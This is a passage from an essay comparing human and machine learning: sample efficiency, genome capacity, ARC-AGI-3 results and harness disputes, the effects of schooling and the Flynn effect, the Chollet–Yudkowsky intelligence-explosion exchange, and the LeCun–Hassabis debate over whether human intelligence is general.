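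*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) raises the deeper objection that, with so little text, a model's built-in biases largely determine what it learns, so its success reveals little about people unless separate evidence shows that people share those biases. This is a serious problem for using the models to explain how children learn. It is less of a problem for comparing learners, since it confirms that the starting point matters a great deal when experience is limited. Children's advantage could then come from a better starting point or from a better way of learning.

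### The argument from training turned round

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, thinks much of it comes from a better way of learning. He made his case in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*.

He argues that when people are good at something their ancestors needed, evolution may have given them a strong prior for it. He accepts this for seeing and moving. It may even explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, since she has recognised cars from an early age. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have supplied such a prior. If people also learn those quickly and reliably, the more likely explanation is that they "have just better machine learning, period".

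Sutskever's argument and the argument from training both start from the premise that evolution did not prepare people for mathematics. The argument from training is that people's mistakes in mathematics are evidence that the brain is a poor mind, while Sutskever argues that their ability to learn it at all is evidence that the brain is an excellent learner. Both can be right, since a pupil may learn the method for multiplying two-digit numbers from thirty examples and still need a minute to multiply 47 by 86, and sometimes get it wrong. In 2020, GPT-3 answered only 29% of two-digit multiplications correctly after training on 300 billion tokens. Later models do far better, but they have also had far more training.

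Sutskever compares today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, because he must have something besides practice. Sutskever suggests that part of the difference may be an inner sense of how well things are going. A learner driver can tell at once that she is driving badly, but a model often gets no signal until it has finished a long attempt and received a mark. He cautions that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make human learning harder to copy.

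He describes people as reliable and robust learners, but they don't look that way in the studies of arithmetic and reasoning, which weakens his claim about how well most people learn. He seems to have in mind people who became good at mathematics or programming, and they are a selected group. The studies don't weaken his claim about how little experience the best learners need. Someone who spent 10,000 hours reading about mathematics at 200 words a minute would take in 120 million words, about a hundred-thousandth of what Llama was trained on.

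### Did evolution do the training?

One could reply that people had a lot of training before they were born. Patel suggested in the interview that evolution might correspond to the long first stage of a model's training. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹ operations, hundreds of trillions of times as many as Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. If all of that counts as the brain's training, the brain has taken more computation to train than any other learner.

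But very little of that experience could have reached a newborn. The human genome has about three billion letters of DNA, each of which can store two bits, so it holds less than a gigabyte. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compared that capacity with the information needed to specify the brain's wiring. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, and he assumed a thousand connections for each. Specifying the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, so a full wiring list would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Llama's trained connections take up about 800 gigabytes, so it starts a new task with about a thousand times as much stored information as a baby's genome could hold.

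Chollet gives another reason to think the inheritance is modest. Knowledge can become inborn only if it affected survival and stayed the same for a very long time, and people share most of their inborn knowledge with other primates, such as monkeys, that don't learn algebra.

Zador instead concluded from his own figures that animals owe much of their ability to innate wiring, and that training artificial networks is more like evolution than like an animal's own learning. Since the genome can't list the connections, it must contain compact rules for growing them. Those rules are evidently very good, since a colt can walk within hours of birth.

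A small amount of the right information can also be very valuable. The school method of multiplication fits on one page and replaces a table of 8,100 answers. Similarly, the genome has no room for much knowledge of mathematics but plenty of room for a good way of learning. This is close to Sutskever's view, so the reply from evolution mostly explains where the brain's way of learning came from and doesn't show that the brain learns badly. It does make the brain's efficiency less surprising, and it leaves open how much searching engineers would have to do to find something as good.

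### Eyes, ears and older circuits

Another reply is that children get far more data than just the words they hear. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which her optic nerves have carried about 10¹⁴ bytes. That is at least as much data as all the text used to train a model like Llama.

Sight helps. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera on one small child's head. Given a word and four pictures, it picked the matching picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But the number of bytes children take in can't be what makes them efficient. Most of what the eye sends is nearly the same from one moment to the next, and blind children learn to talk without any of it. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found in 1985 that, after a slow start, the blind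 children they studied spoke much as sighted children do. One used "look" to mean exploring with her hands. In the 2024 BabyLM Challenge, no team that trained a model on pictures as well as text beat the organisers' baseline models. Children may gain more from being able to act and find out what happens, which a count of bytes doesn't measure.

The last reply is that mathematics and programming are less new to the brain than they look, because people learn them with older circuits, as neuronal recycling would predict. Brain scans support this for mathematics. In 2016 Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene found that when professional mathematicians judged advanced statements, they used areas that also respond to simple numbers and made little use of language areas, so an old prior seems to help them. Programming is a better case for Sutskever. In 2020 Anna Ivanova and colleagues found that reading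 computer code mainly engages a network that people use for many kinds of difficult tasks. That network is old too, but if it serves for almost any hard task, it is closer to a general way of learning than to a head start in programming.

### New games in few moves

The comparisons so far have started at birth or at the beginning of a model's training, but a comparison can also start when the learner first meets a new task. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, designed the ARC-AGI-3 test for this. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the test consists of small games on a grid of coloured squares. The player gets no instructions and must discover the rules and even the aim by trial and error. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, only ideas that most psychologists who study infants think are inborn or develop very early, such as objects, shapes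 and simple physics.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people. For each level, the baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A machine's efficiency is the baseline divided by its own number of actions, and its score is the square of that. If people need 10 actions and the machine needs 20, it gets 25% for the level. If it needed 100, it would get 1%, but the testers stop it at about five times the human number. The designers limit the credit for beating people and give later levels more weight.

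When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people can solve each one. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified if at least two finished it. Many games had six or more finishers, but plenty of people failed. The baseline leaves out anyone who failed a level, so it describes successful players rather than typical ones.

At the launch of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best of the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model earns about 4% or more for any level it finishes before the cut-off, so these models must have failed nearly all the levels rather than finished them slowly. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. It scored 99.9% with a different harness that used features OpenAI had built for its own models, according to ARC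 Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The difference is in what the model can remember. The standard harness lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's features also preserve its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long games to fit in its memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that these features roughly tripled the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 96.7% with these features even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

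Critics objected to the higher figure. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* pointed out that rival developers can't use OpenAI's features. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. The fair figure for comparing models with each other is 62.7%, but it is less clear which figure is fair for comparing a model with people, because people remember what they were thinking a move ago. With its memory intact, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to still need more exploration than people even after they could solve the games, and says it was wrong.

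The score counts only moves. It leaves out how much thinking a model does between them, and the 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted. The score also leaves out what Astra learned beforehand, and outsiders can't check how many similar games its training included. ARC Prize suspects that such preparation inflated scores on its two earlier tests. For example, Google's Gemini 3 used the right number for each colour in one of those puzzles without being told the code. But adults also bring a lifetime of experience to the games, so leaving out earlier training favours both sides.

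Taking few moves also doesn't show that a machine learns the way people do. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) warns against defining good reasoning as human-like efficiency, since two players can make similar moves for different reasons. The games are also small and follow fixed rules, unlike a new job. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

Sutskever's claim that people learn from far less experience than machines still holds when all experience is counted, from birth or from the start of training, but not for every new task given to an already trained machine. Human learning ability can't be an upper limit either, since in at least these games a machine has already outperformed the people it was tested against.

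## How much of human ability belongs to the brain, and how much to culture and tools?

The adults who played the ARC-AGI-3 games had been to school and had used screens for years, so their scores, like those of almost all adults, don't show what a brain can do by itself. "Human ability" can mean what an untaught brain, a schooled brain, a schooled person with pen and paper, or a whole society can do. These abilities differ greatly, even on an ordinary task like finding the area of a field.

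### One field, four measurements

Suppose the field has five unequal sides. An adult with no schooling can see whether it is much larger than the field next door, and if she has ploughed it, she knows how many days that takes. She may misjudge which field is larger when their shapes differ, because the distance round a field is easier to judge than its area. A square field with sides of 100 metres and a strip of 160 metres by 40 both need 400 metres of fence, but the square contains over 50% more land. In the second century BC, the historian Polybius complained that most people judged the size of a city by the length of its walls.

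A schooled adult knows how to find the area of any field with straight sides by dividing it into triangles and adding up their areas, each of which is half the base times the height. Without paper, she may well not finish the calculation for a five-sided field, because it divides into three triangles and she has to remember each area while she calculates the next.

With paper and a tape measure, she can get the answer. She measures how far east and north each corner lies from the first one. Say the other four are at (100, 10), (130, 70), (60, 110) and (10, 80), in metres. She then multiplies crosswise and subtracts, once for each triangle:

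$$100 \times 70 - 130 \times 10 = 5{,}700$$
$$130 \times 110 - 60 \times 70 = 10{,}100$$
$$60 \times 80 - 10 \times 110 = 3{,}700$$

Each result is twice the area of one triangle. They add up to 19,500, so the field covers 9,750 square metres.

A farmer today can measure a field by walking round its boundary with a phone that uses satellite signals to calculate the area. He doesn't need to know any geometry, and nobody could have built the phone and the satellites alone. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) use the word "techne" for this wider ability to solve problems, for example with technology, and distinguish it from an individual's intelligence. The farmer has far more techne than one who worked before these tools existed, but his brain may be no better.

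### What people get from one another

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that much of what looks like innate intelligence is know-how that built up over generations. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian desert in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people lived well there, partly on cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers learned to gather and grind nardoo but apparently didn't learn the rest of the preparation, and they grew weaker however much they ate. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the local method probably removed most of the enzyme. Burke and Wills died, but their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

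Henrich adds that people often don't know why their methods work. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this with chains of five students. Each student had five attempts at arranging weights on a wheel to make it roll faster down a track, then passed their last two arrangements to the next student. The wheels got faster along the chain, but the later students understood the physics no better than the earlier ones.

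However, the students had only four weights to move, so even random changes could produce improvements. Making a poisonous plant safe to eat involves many more choices, and somebody had to think of each step. Pinker has argued that foragers get much of their knowledge by reasoning about causes, as trackers do. Dingoes lived around the same creek for thousands of years without learning to make nardoo cakes. Henrich's examples show that clever newcomers can't quickly replace local know-how, but not that the brain had little to do with producing it.

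Human brains seem to be especially good at learning from others. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but far better at copying a solution that someone had shown them.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks that even this ability is largely learned. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she argues that children acquire not only knowledge from other people but also some ways of thinking that most people attribute to genes. She includes imitation, language and the understanding of what others believe, and compares learning them to learning to read. Some evidence comes from deaf adults in Nicaragua who used an early form of the country's new sign language, which had few words for mental states. Jennie Pyers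 and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that these adults were poor at predicting what someone with a false belief would do. When tested again two years after the first test, the adults had learned more of these words and did better.

The same sign language is a problem for Heyes's claim about language itself, because deaf children developed much of its grammar without any adult to learn it from. She also has to explain why apes that grow up among people don't acquire these ways of thinking. She accepts that people are born with some advantages, such as more attention to faces and voices and a better general capacity to learn, so the disagreement is partly about how large those advantages are.

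The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) and later books that words and methods are programs that culture installs in a brain, letting it do things it could never do untaught. This describes the field example quite well, since learning about triangles lets a pupil solve problems that she couldn't solve the day before. But Dan Sperber has objected that people rarely copy ideas as computers copy files. A pupil sees a few examples and works out the rule, so her own reasoning supplies much of the "program". That would also explain why pupils with the same teacher end up with slightly different methods, some of them wrong.

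Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further in "The Extended Mind" (1998), arguing that parts of a mind can lie outside the head. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, while Inga, whose memory is normal, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that if Otto always has the notebook with him and trusts it automatically, it does for him what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reply that a thing doesn't become part of a thinker just because she uses it to think. They add that notebooks work quite differently from memory. For instance, people remember the first and last items on a list best, while a notebook keeps them all equally well.

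Whether the paper is part of the surveyor's mind matters less for comparing people with machines, because a fair comparison must in either case specify whether she can use it.

### What a year of school adds

People who do well on intelligence tests tend to stay in education longer, so comparing them with people who left early would exaggerate the effect of schooling. In *How much does education improve intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined three kinds of study that reduce this problem, covering 42 datasets and 615,812 people. They reported the gains in IQ points, on a scale where the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

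| Whom the studies compare | Average age at the later test | Gain per extra year |
|---|---|---|
| People with equal childhood scores but different amounts of later education | 63 | 1.2 |
| People educated before and after a law lengthened compulsory schooling | 48 | 2.1 |
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 10 | 5.2 |

The average over all the studies was 3.4 points, but the true figure is uncertain because each method has a weakness. Childhood tests are imprecise, so studies that use them to match people attribute some existing differences to education. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues, 2024) corrected for measurement error in one British dataset and estimated the gain from a year of higher education at 0.4 points, instead of the usual estimate of about 1. New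 laws mostly affect pupils who would otherwise have left school as soon as they could, and who may not be typical. The studies of school starting dates found the largest gains, but nobody had followed the children to see whether the gains lasted into adulthood. Many of their tests also covered things that schools teach directly, and the gain on those was 6.2 points, compared with 3.8 on the rest.

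Twelve years at 3.4 points each would add up to about 41 points, but there is no good evidence that the gains accumulate like that. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suspect that later years add less.

It is also unclear whether school makes people more intelligent in general or better at particular things. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise what the tests have in common as a general factor, or *g*. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) analysed data from 1,091 Scots who took ten mental tests at about 70. Most had also taken an intelligence test at 11. The model that best fitted the results linked education directly to seven of the ten tests and not to *g*. The strongest link was with remembering a story, and there was no clear link with repeating digits backwards. This is only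 one group, and nobody assigned their schooling at random, but the result suggests that school teaches many separate skills.

Research on transfer, the use of learning from one task on a different one, supports the same conclusion. In 2017 Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed experiments on training in chess, music and short-term memory. People got better at what they practised and sometimes at very similar tasks. But in the better experiments, which also gave the comparison group an engaging activity, training had almost no benefit for distant skills such as mathematics or general reasoning.

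Some learning does transfer more widely. Half an hour spent learning about the law of large numbers helped people solve problems about unfamiliar subjects, because the rule applies to all of them, while most of what a chess player learns is about chess. *Education Is Positively and Causally Linked With Spatial Navigation Ability* uses laws that raised the school-leaving age to argue that education improves people's ability to navigate in a video game, a skill few schools teach. If this is right, schooling has some effects well beyond the curriculum, although the study of Scots suggests that these don't come from raising *g*.

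### Higher scores from the same brains

Average scores on intelligence tests rose throughout the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* puts the worldwide rise between 1909 and 2013 at about 30 points. By the standards of 2013, the average person of 1909 would have scored about 70, around the score at which doctors begin to consider an intellectual disability. Genes can't have changed nearly fast enough to explain the rise.

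Flynn thought that people had learned to classify things and reason about hypothetical cases. A child today who is asked what dogs and rabbits have in common is likely to answer that both are mammals, which earns full marks. In Flynn's account, a child in 1900 would have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. That answer draws on everyday experience, as did those of Luria's villagers, who preferred to talk about bears they had seen.

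Critics call the gains "hollow" because they don't look like a rise in *g*. *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) examined the test scores of 1,187 twins in and around Louisville, Kentucky, from 1957 to 1999. Overall scores rose by about three points a decade, but on eight of the test's eleven parts, the change was larger or smaller than a rise in *g* alone would produce. The researchers still reject the word "hollow". They say that *g* is a statistical summary, not intelligence itself, and that nobody dismisses the harm from iodine deficiency or fetal alcohol syndrome because it affects some abilities more than others.

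An uneven gain in IQ scores can still be real, but a 30-point difference between generations can't mean the same as a 30-point difference between two people today. People with average scores in 1909 ran farms, shops and railways, and did not struggle with daily life. Something improved, but the improvement was probably narrower than a 30-point gain implies.

In several countries, test scores have now stopped rising or begun to fall. According to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, Norwegian conscripts' scores rose until the mid-1990s, then fell sharply in arithmetic and vocabulary. One study it covers attributes these declines to people's reliance on digital tools for calculation and to outdated vocabulary tests. Danish and Finnish scores have also fallen.

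Some apparent declines in test scores disappear once researchers allow for questions that worked differently for the groups being compared. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) describes one such case in France between 1999 and 2009. In the paper's own Austrian data, scores were still rising between 2005 and 2018. But the study of German students found a decline between 2012 and 2022 on tests that had passed this kind of check, so changes in how the questions worked can't explain every decline.

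If Norwegians are worse at arithmetic because they use their phones for it, an intelligence test measures the skill their brains have lost but not how much better their society has become at calculating.

### A better brain in the same civilisation

Chollet used the importance of culture to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which an AI slightly more capable than people designs a better one, and each new AI does the same. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he says that a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, other people and everything they have written and built. Children who grow up without human company don't develop human abilities. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape," he writes. He adds that if people were held back by their brains, those with extraordinary IQs would be extraordinarily powerful, which they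 aren't. So he expects that an AI with a superhuman brain, living in a human body in today's world, would achieve about as much as a clever person does. He thinks only civilisation as a whole can produce a superhuman AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He asks why the same argument doesn't prove that people can't do much more than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, and even the cleverest have never built a rocket.

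Psychologists have come close to testing this directly by raising apes among people. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son. For a while she responded to more spoken requests than he did, but in nine months she never learned to talk. Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up among researchers, got much further. He learned to use a few hundred symbols, and in tests in the late 1980s he correctly carried out 72% of about 660 spoken requests, slightly more than a two-year-old girl did. But he did not go on to learn to read and do arithmetic, as children do, so growing up among people is not enough to produce these abilities without a human brain.

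Yudkowsky also has a good answer to the point about high IQs. All human brains have nearly the same design, and Einstein's was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's, so the modest differences between human brains can't show what a large difference would do. As for children without human company, he points out that the visual part of the brain also fails to develop properly without light. Evolution can rely on anything that is always present, so a brain's need for outside input doesn't show how much of the finished ability comes from that input.

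His example of a machine that did without culture is less convincing. People built up their knowledge of the board game Go over many generations, and nobody could reinvent it alone and then beat a master. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from the rules and surpassed that knowledge after three days of playing against itself. But a program can play millions of games of Go because the rules are fixed and the winner is clear at once. Most of civilisation's knowledge is closer to knowing how to prepare nardoo, which AlphaGo Zero could not have learned by playing against itself.

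A chess match that Yudkowsky mentions is better evidence about brains. In 1999 Kasparov beat a team of thousands of people who chose their moves together online with advice from strong players. Kasparov and his opponents could all study the same chess books, so the match shows how much one brain can matter when both sides share a culture. Yudkowsky uses it to argue that human brains work together inefficiently, although groups did better than individuals on Wason's card task and in forecasting.

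Chollet is right that a better brain without civilisation would achieve little, but an AI could draw on civilisation too. Language models already train on far more text than anyone could read, and Chollet gives no good reason to think that a better brain with access to that much text would gain little. Yudkowsky shows that brains matter a great deal even in identical surroundings, but we can't infer from his comparison with chimpanzees how much a brain better than ours would add. The step from ape to human may have been unusually large because it brought the ability to build on other people's discoveries, which humans already have.

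### Inheriting other people's work

Surveyors in ancient Babylonia and Egypt often found the area of a four-sided field by averaging each pair of opposite sides and multiplying the two averages. This works for rectangles but gives too high a figure for every other shape. If a field has four sides of 100 metres but is slanted so that opposite sides are 80 metres apart, its area is 8,000 square metres, but the rule gives 10,000. Egyptian scribes were still using the rule around 100 BC, well over a thousand years after the Babylonians had. With the same kind of brain and a few lessons, a twelve-year-old can divide a field into triangles and find its area more accurately than those surveyors did.

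Lessons teach her in a few hours a method that took many people a very long time to find. She would almost certainly never have discovered it herself, and in the argument from training, her need for lessons counts as a sign of a weak brain. But the length of an education depends on how much people have already discovered, as well as on how hard it is for the brain to learn. If mathematicians discover another useful theorem and schools begin to teach it, education gets longer even though nobody's brain has become worse.

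The long training each person needs limits what humans can learn. Yudkowsky points out that every newborn has to start from scratch, so as knowledge grows, each person can learn a smaller share of it in a lifetime.

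## Are human minds general, or only specialised for human tasks?

Life is too short for anyone to learn more than a small share of what people know. A person might still be able to learn any part of it she chose, or there may be things that no human could learn in any amount of time. If there are no such things, the best possible mind would be quicker than ours but could not understand anything that we can't. Two of the best-known people in AI argued about this in public in December 2025.

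### Is Magnus Carlsen good at chess?

Yann LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, began the argument on a podcast, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), by saying there is no such thing as general intelligence. He said that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his main example, that people play chess badly because they lack the speed and memory to search through the possible moves.

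Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from, but claimed that the brain's design can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess. Elon Musk agreed, writing "Demis is right," according to Webull.

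Two months later, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), who include LeCun, set out his side's case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that evolution made people good at what their survival required, and that people can't see what they are bad at. They call it circular to define generality by what humans do and then use humans as the model of it. They conclude that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because programs now beat him easily and such programs are no longer hard to write.

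This conclusion is less damaging than it sounds. Goldfeder and colleagues say that Carlsen isn't "objectively" good at chess, but their evidence is a comparison with programs, which is no more objective than a comparison with people. A program doesn't become bad at chess when a later one easily beats it. Perfect play would be an objective standard, but nobody has worked out what it is from the opening position. A mind can also be general without being the best at anything, just as a family doctor has a general practice even though a specialist knows more about each organ.

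Their argument is stronger when they look for things that people can't do at all, but these are surprisingly hard to find. They give echolocation as one example of something that animals do and people can't do at a high level. In 2021 Liam Norman and colleagues trained 12 blind and 14 sighted people for ten weeks to click their tongues and listen to the echoes. Both groups became better at judging objects and finding their way through virtual mazes. The participants were still far worse than bats, but they had partly learned a skill that their ancestors almost certainly never needed.

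### What a person with paper can compute

Hassabis's claim that the brain is general "in the Turing Machine sense" refers to an idea from 1936. Alan Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, following a fixed list of rules. For example, this machine adds one to a binary number, starting at the right-hand digit:

- If the digit is 1, change it to 0 and move one square left.
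- If the digit is 0 or the square is blank, write 1 and stop.

Given 1011 (eleven), it changes the last two digits to 0 and the next one to 1, giving 1100 (twelve).

Turing also showed that one machine can do the work of any other if its tape contains a description of that machine. A system that can do this, given unlimited memory, is Turing complete, even if it looks nothing like a tape and a reader. The mathematician Richard Elwes answers the objection that brains aren't built like Turing machines by pointing out that his phone isn't either. In *AI and the Church-Turing Thesis*, Elwes (2012) explains that computing systems above a certain complexity can all imitate one another. *Turing Complete*, a set of university lecture notes, mentions a proof that neurons can in theory run any program that can be written in Java.

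A person with enough paper is Turing complete in this sense. Turing based his machine on a clerk calculating with pencil and paper, and a child who multiplies 47 by 86 by the school method is following the same kind of rules. A person without paper isn't Turing complete, because human memory is finite, but no real computer is either, for the same reason.

However, being Turing complete takes very little intelligence. In 1996 Yurii Rogozhin described a universal machine with only 22 rules, and nobody would say it has general intelligence. It can run any program it is given, but it can't find one itself. Hassabis's claim is about learning, which is much harder than running a given program.

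The claim that a brain can learn anything computable is false if taken literally, and it would be false of any computer too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the essential argument in 1963. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can make a sequence by running the program and always writing down the opposite of its prediction. A computer can generate this sequence, yet the program gets every digit wrong, however much of the sequence it sees. For instance, if the program first predicts 0 and then always predicts the previous digit, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. A person would spot this pattern at once, but if her brain works like a program, she would get every digit wrong in some other sequence made the same way.

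Hassabis probably meant, more loosely, that a person could learn any particular skill a machine can have, given the right training. Putnam's argument doesn't apply to that claim. But Turing completeness doesn't establish it either, because a person can carry out a method she is given without being able to discover or understand it.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Both sides also mention the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) illustrates it with the colour of the sky. Suppose the sky can be blue or green, and a forecaster who has watched it for three days has to predict the fourth. There are sixteen possible four-day histories. A forecaster who always predicts the previous day's colour is right in eight of them, and one who always predicts the opposite colour is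 right in the other eight. If all sixteen count equally, no forecaster can do better than a coin toss, even after three blue days. The same holds for longer histories, so green would still be as likely as blue after a thousand years of blue skies.

The no free lunch theorem shows that every learning method is right about 50% of the time on cases it hasn't seen, averaged over every possible way of sorting things into two groups. Goldfeder and colleagues take this to mean that no intelligence can be good at everything, so AI developers should build specialised systems.

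The conclusion depends on counting every possible problem equally, and nearly all possible problems are meaningless. We can see this using Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of digits. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a very short program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses usually have no description much shorter than the full list. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for how rare simple strings are. Fewer than one in 10²⁹ strings of a million binary digits can be shortened by even 100 digits. So the average in the theorem is almost entirely over noise, which nobody can predict or needs to predict.

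Real problems are different because they contain patterns, and problems that look unrelated often contain similar ones. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on things like airline delays and clicks on advertisements, rearranged them as pictures, and gave them to neural networks designed for photographs. The tables had none of the spatial structure these networks exploit, but the networks still learned patterns that held for new cases. The networks and the data seem to share a bias towards simple explanations.

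Some specialisation is still necessary, as Hassabis accepted, because a learner has to assume something about the world. But the assumption can be as broad as "simple patterns are more common than complicated ones", which would help with both physics and plumbing. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a learner who assumes this does better than chance if the assumption is true, although they admit that their proof guarantees only a tiny improvement. We therefore can't use the no-free-lunch theorem to determine whether human brains are specialised for hunting and gathering or for almost any problem with a pattern in it.

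### A score over every possible environment

The "universal intelligence" that Hassabis distinguished from general intelligence has a formal definition, which Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg published in 2007. (Legg later founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.) They define an agent's intelligence as its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and calculate it as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

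Here π is the agent and ϒ(π) is its score. E is the set of all environments a computer could simulate, and μ is one of them. It might be a maze, a card game or a stock market, provided it gives the agent rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in binary digits of the shortest program that simulates it. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra digit.

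Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10, and so weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that gets full reward in the simplest and none in the other two scores 0.125. An agent that gets half the reward in the simplest and full reward in the other two scores about 0.095. The first agent scores higher despite failing in two of the three environments, because the simplest one has most of the weight.

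Unlike Chollet's measure, this one ignores how much experience the agent needed beforehand. It avoids the main difficulty with the No Free Lunch theorem by giving noise very little weight. But nobody can calculate it exactly either, and it also depends on the programming language, because changing the language can change which environments count as simple. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed that this dependence is strong enough to make the ranking of agents subjective.

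People don't come close to a perfect score, since they would fail in any environment that required, say, remembering a million digits. No machine comes close either. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, gets the highest possible score by definition, but no computer could run it. If "general" means "universal", LeCun is right that people aren't general, and nothing anyone builds will be general either.

### Scrambled pictures

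LeCun made a more concrete argument in an earlier interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. He treats each fibre as carrying one binary digit, and argues that a visual cortex could learn only a tiny fraction of the possible ways of sorting those signals.

The number of ways to sort pictures into two groups grows extremely fast as the pictures gain pixels. Two black-or-white pixels can make four pictures, which can be sorted in 16 ways. Three pixels can make eight pictures, which can be sorted in 256 ways. With 60 pixels there are about 10¹⁸ pictures, so specifying one way of sorting them takes about 10¹⁸ yes-or-no choices. By Zador's figures, describing all the wiring in a brain takes only about 4 × 10¹⁵. So almost none of the ways of sorting 60-pixel pictures correspond to any possible wiring of a brain.

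Goldfeder and colleagues use the same reasoning when they say that people can represent only an "infinitesimal fraction" of possible functions. But this is equally true of every machine. A computer that stored a binary digit on every atom in the observable universe could still represent only a tiny fraction of the ways to sort pictures on a grid of 17 by 17 pixels. Nearly all of these ways are as patternless as coin tosses, so nobody loses anything by being unable to learn them.

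LeCun's other thought experiment is much better, because it involves a task that does have a pattern. A device over the eyes moves every pixel to a different place, chosen at random but always the same. The device preserves all the information, but LeCun is sure that the visual cortex could never learn to see through it, because the cortex's cells connect mainly to their neighbours, and signals from neighbouring points would arrive far apart. In the 1890s the psychologist George Stratton wore lenses that turned the world upside down, and after several days he could get about quite well. This doesn't count against LeCun, because the lenses kept neighbouring points together.

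If he is right, human vision is specialised for a world in which nearby points go together. In 2007 Nicolas Le Roux and colleagues wrote a program to unscramble pixels, using the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to vary together. It needed only about a thousand pictures to work out roughly where a thousand pixels belonged. A person wearing the device who understood this method could still use it to restore the picture and then look at the result. Her ability to reason about the problem is not specialised in the way her visual cortex is.

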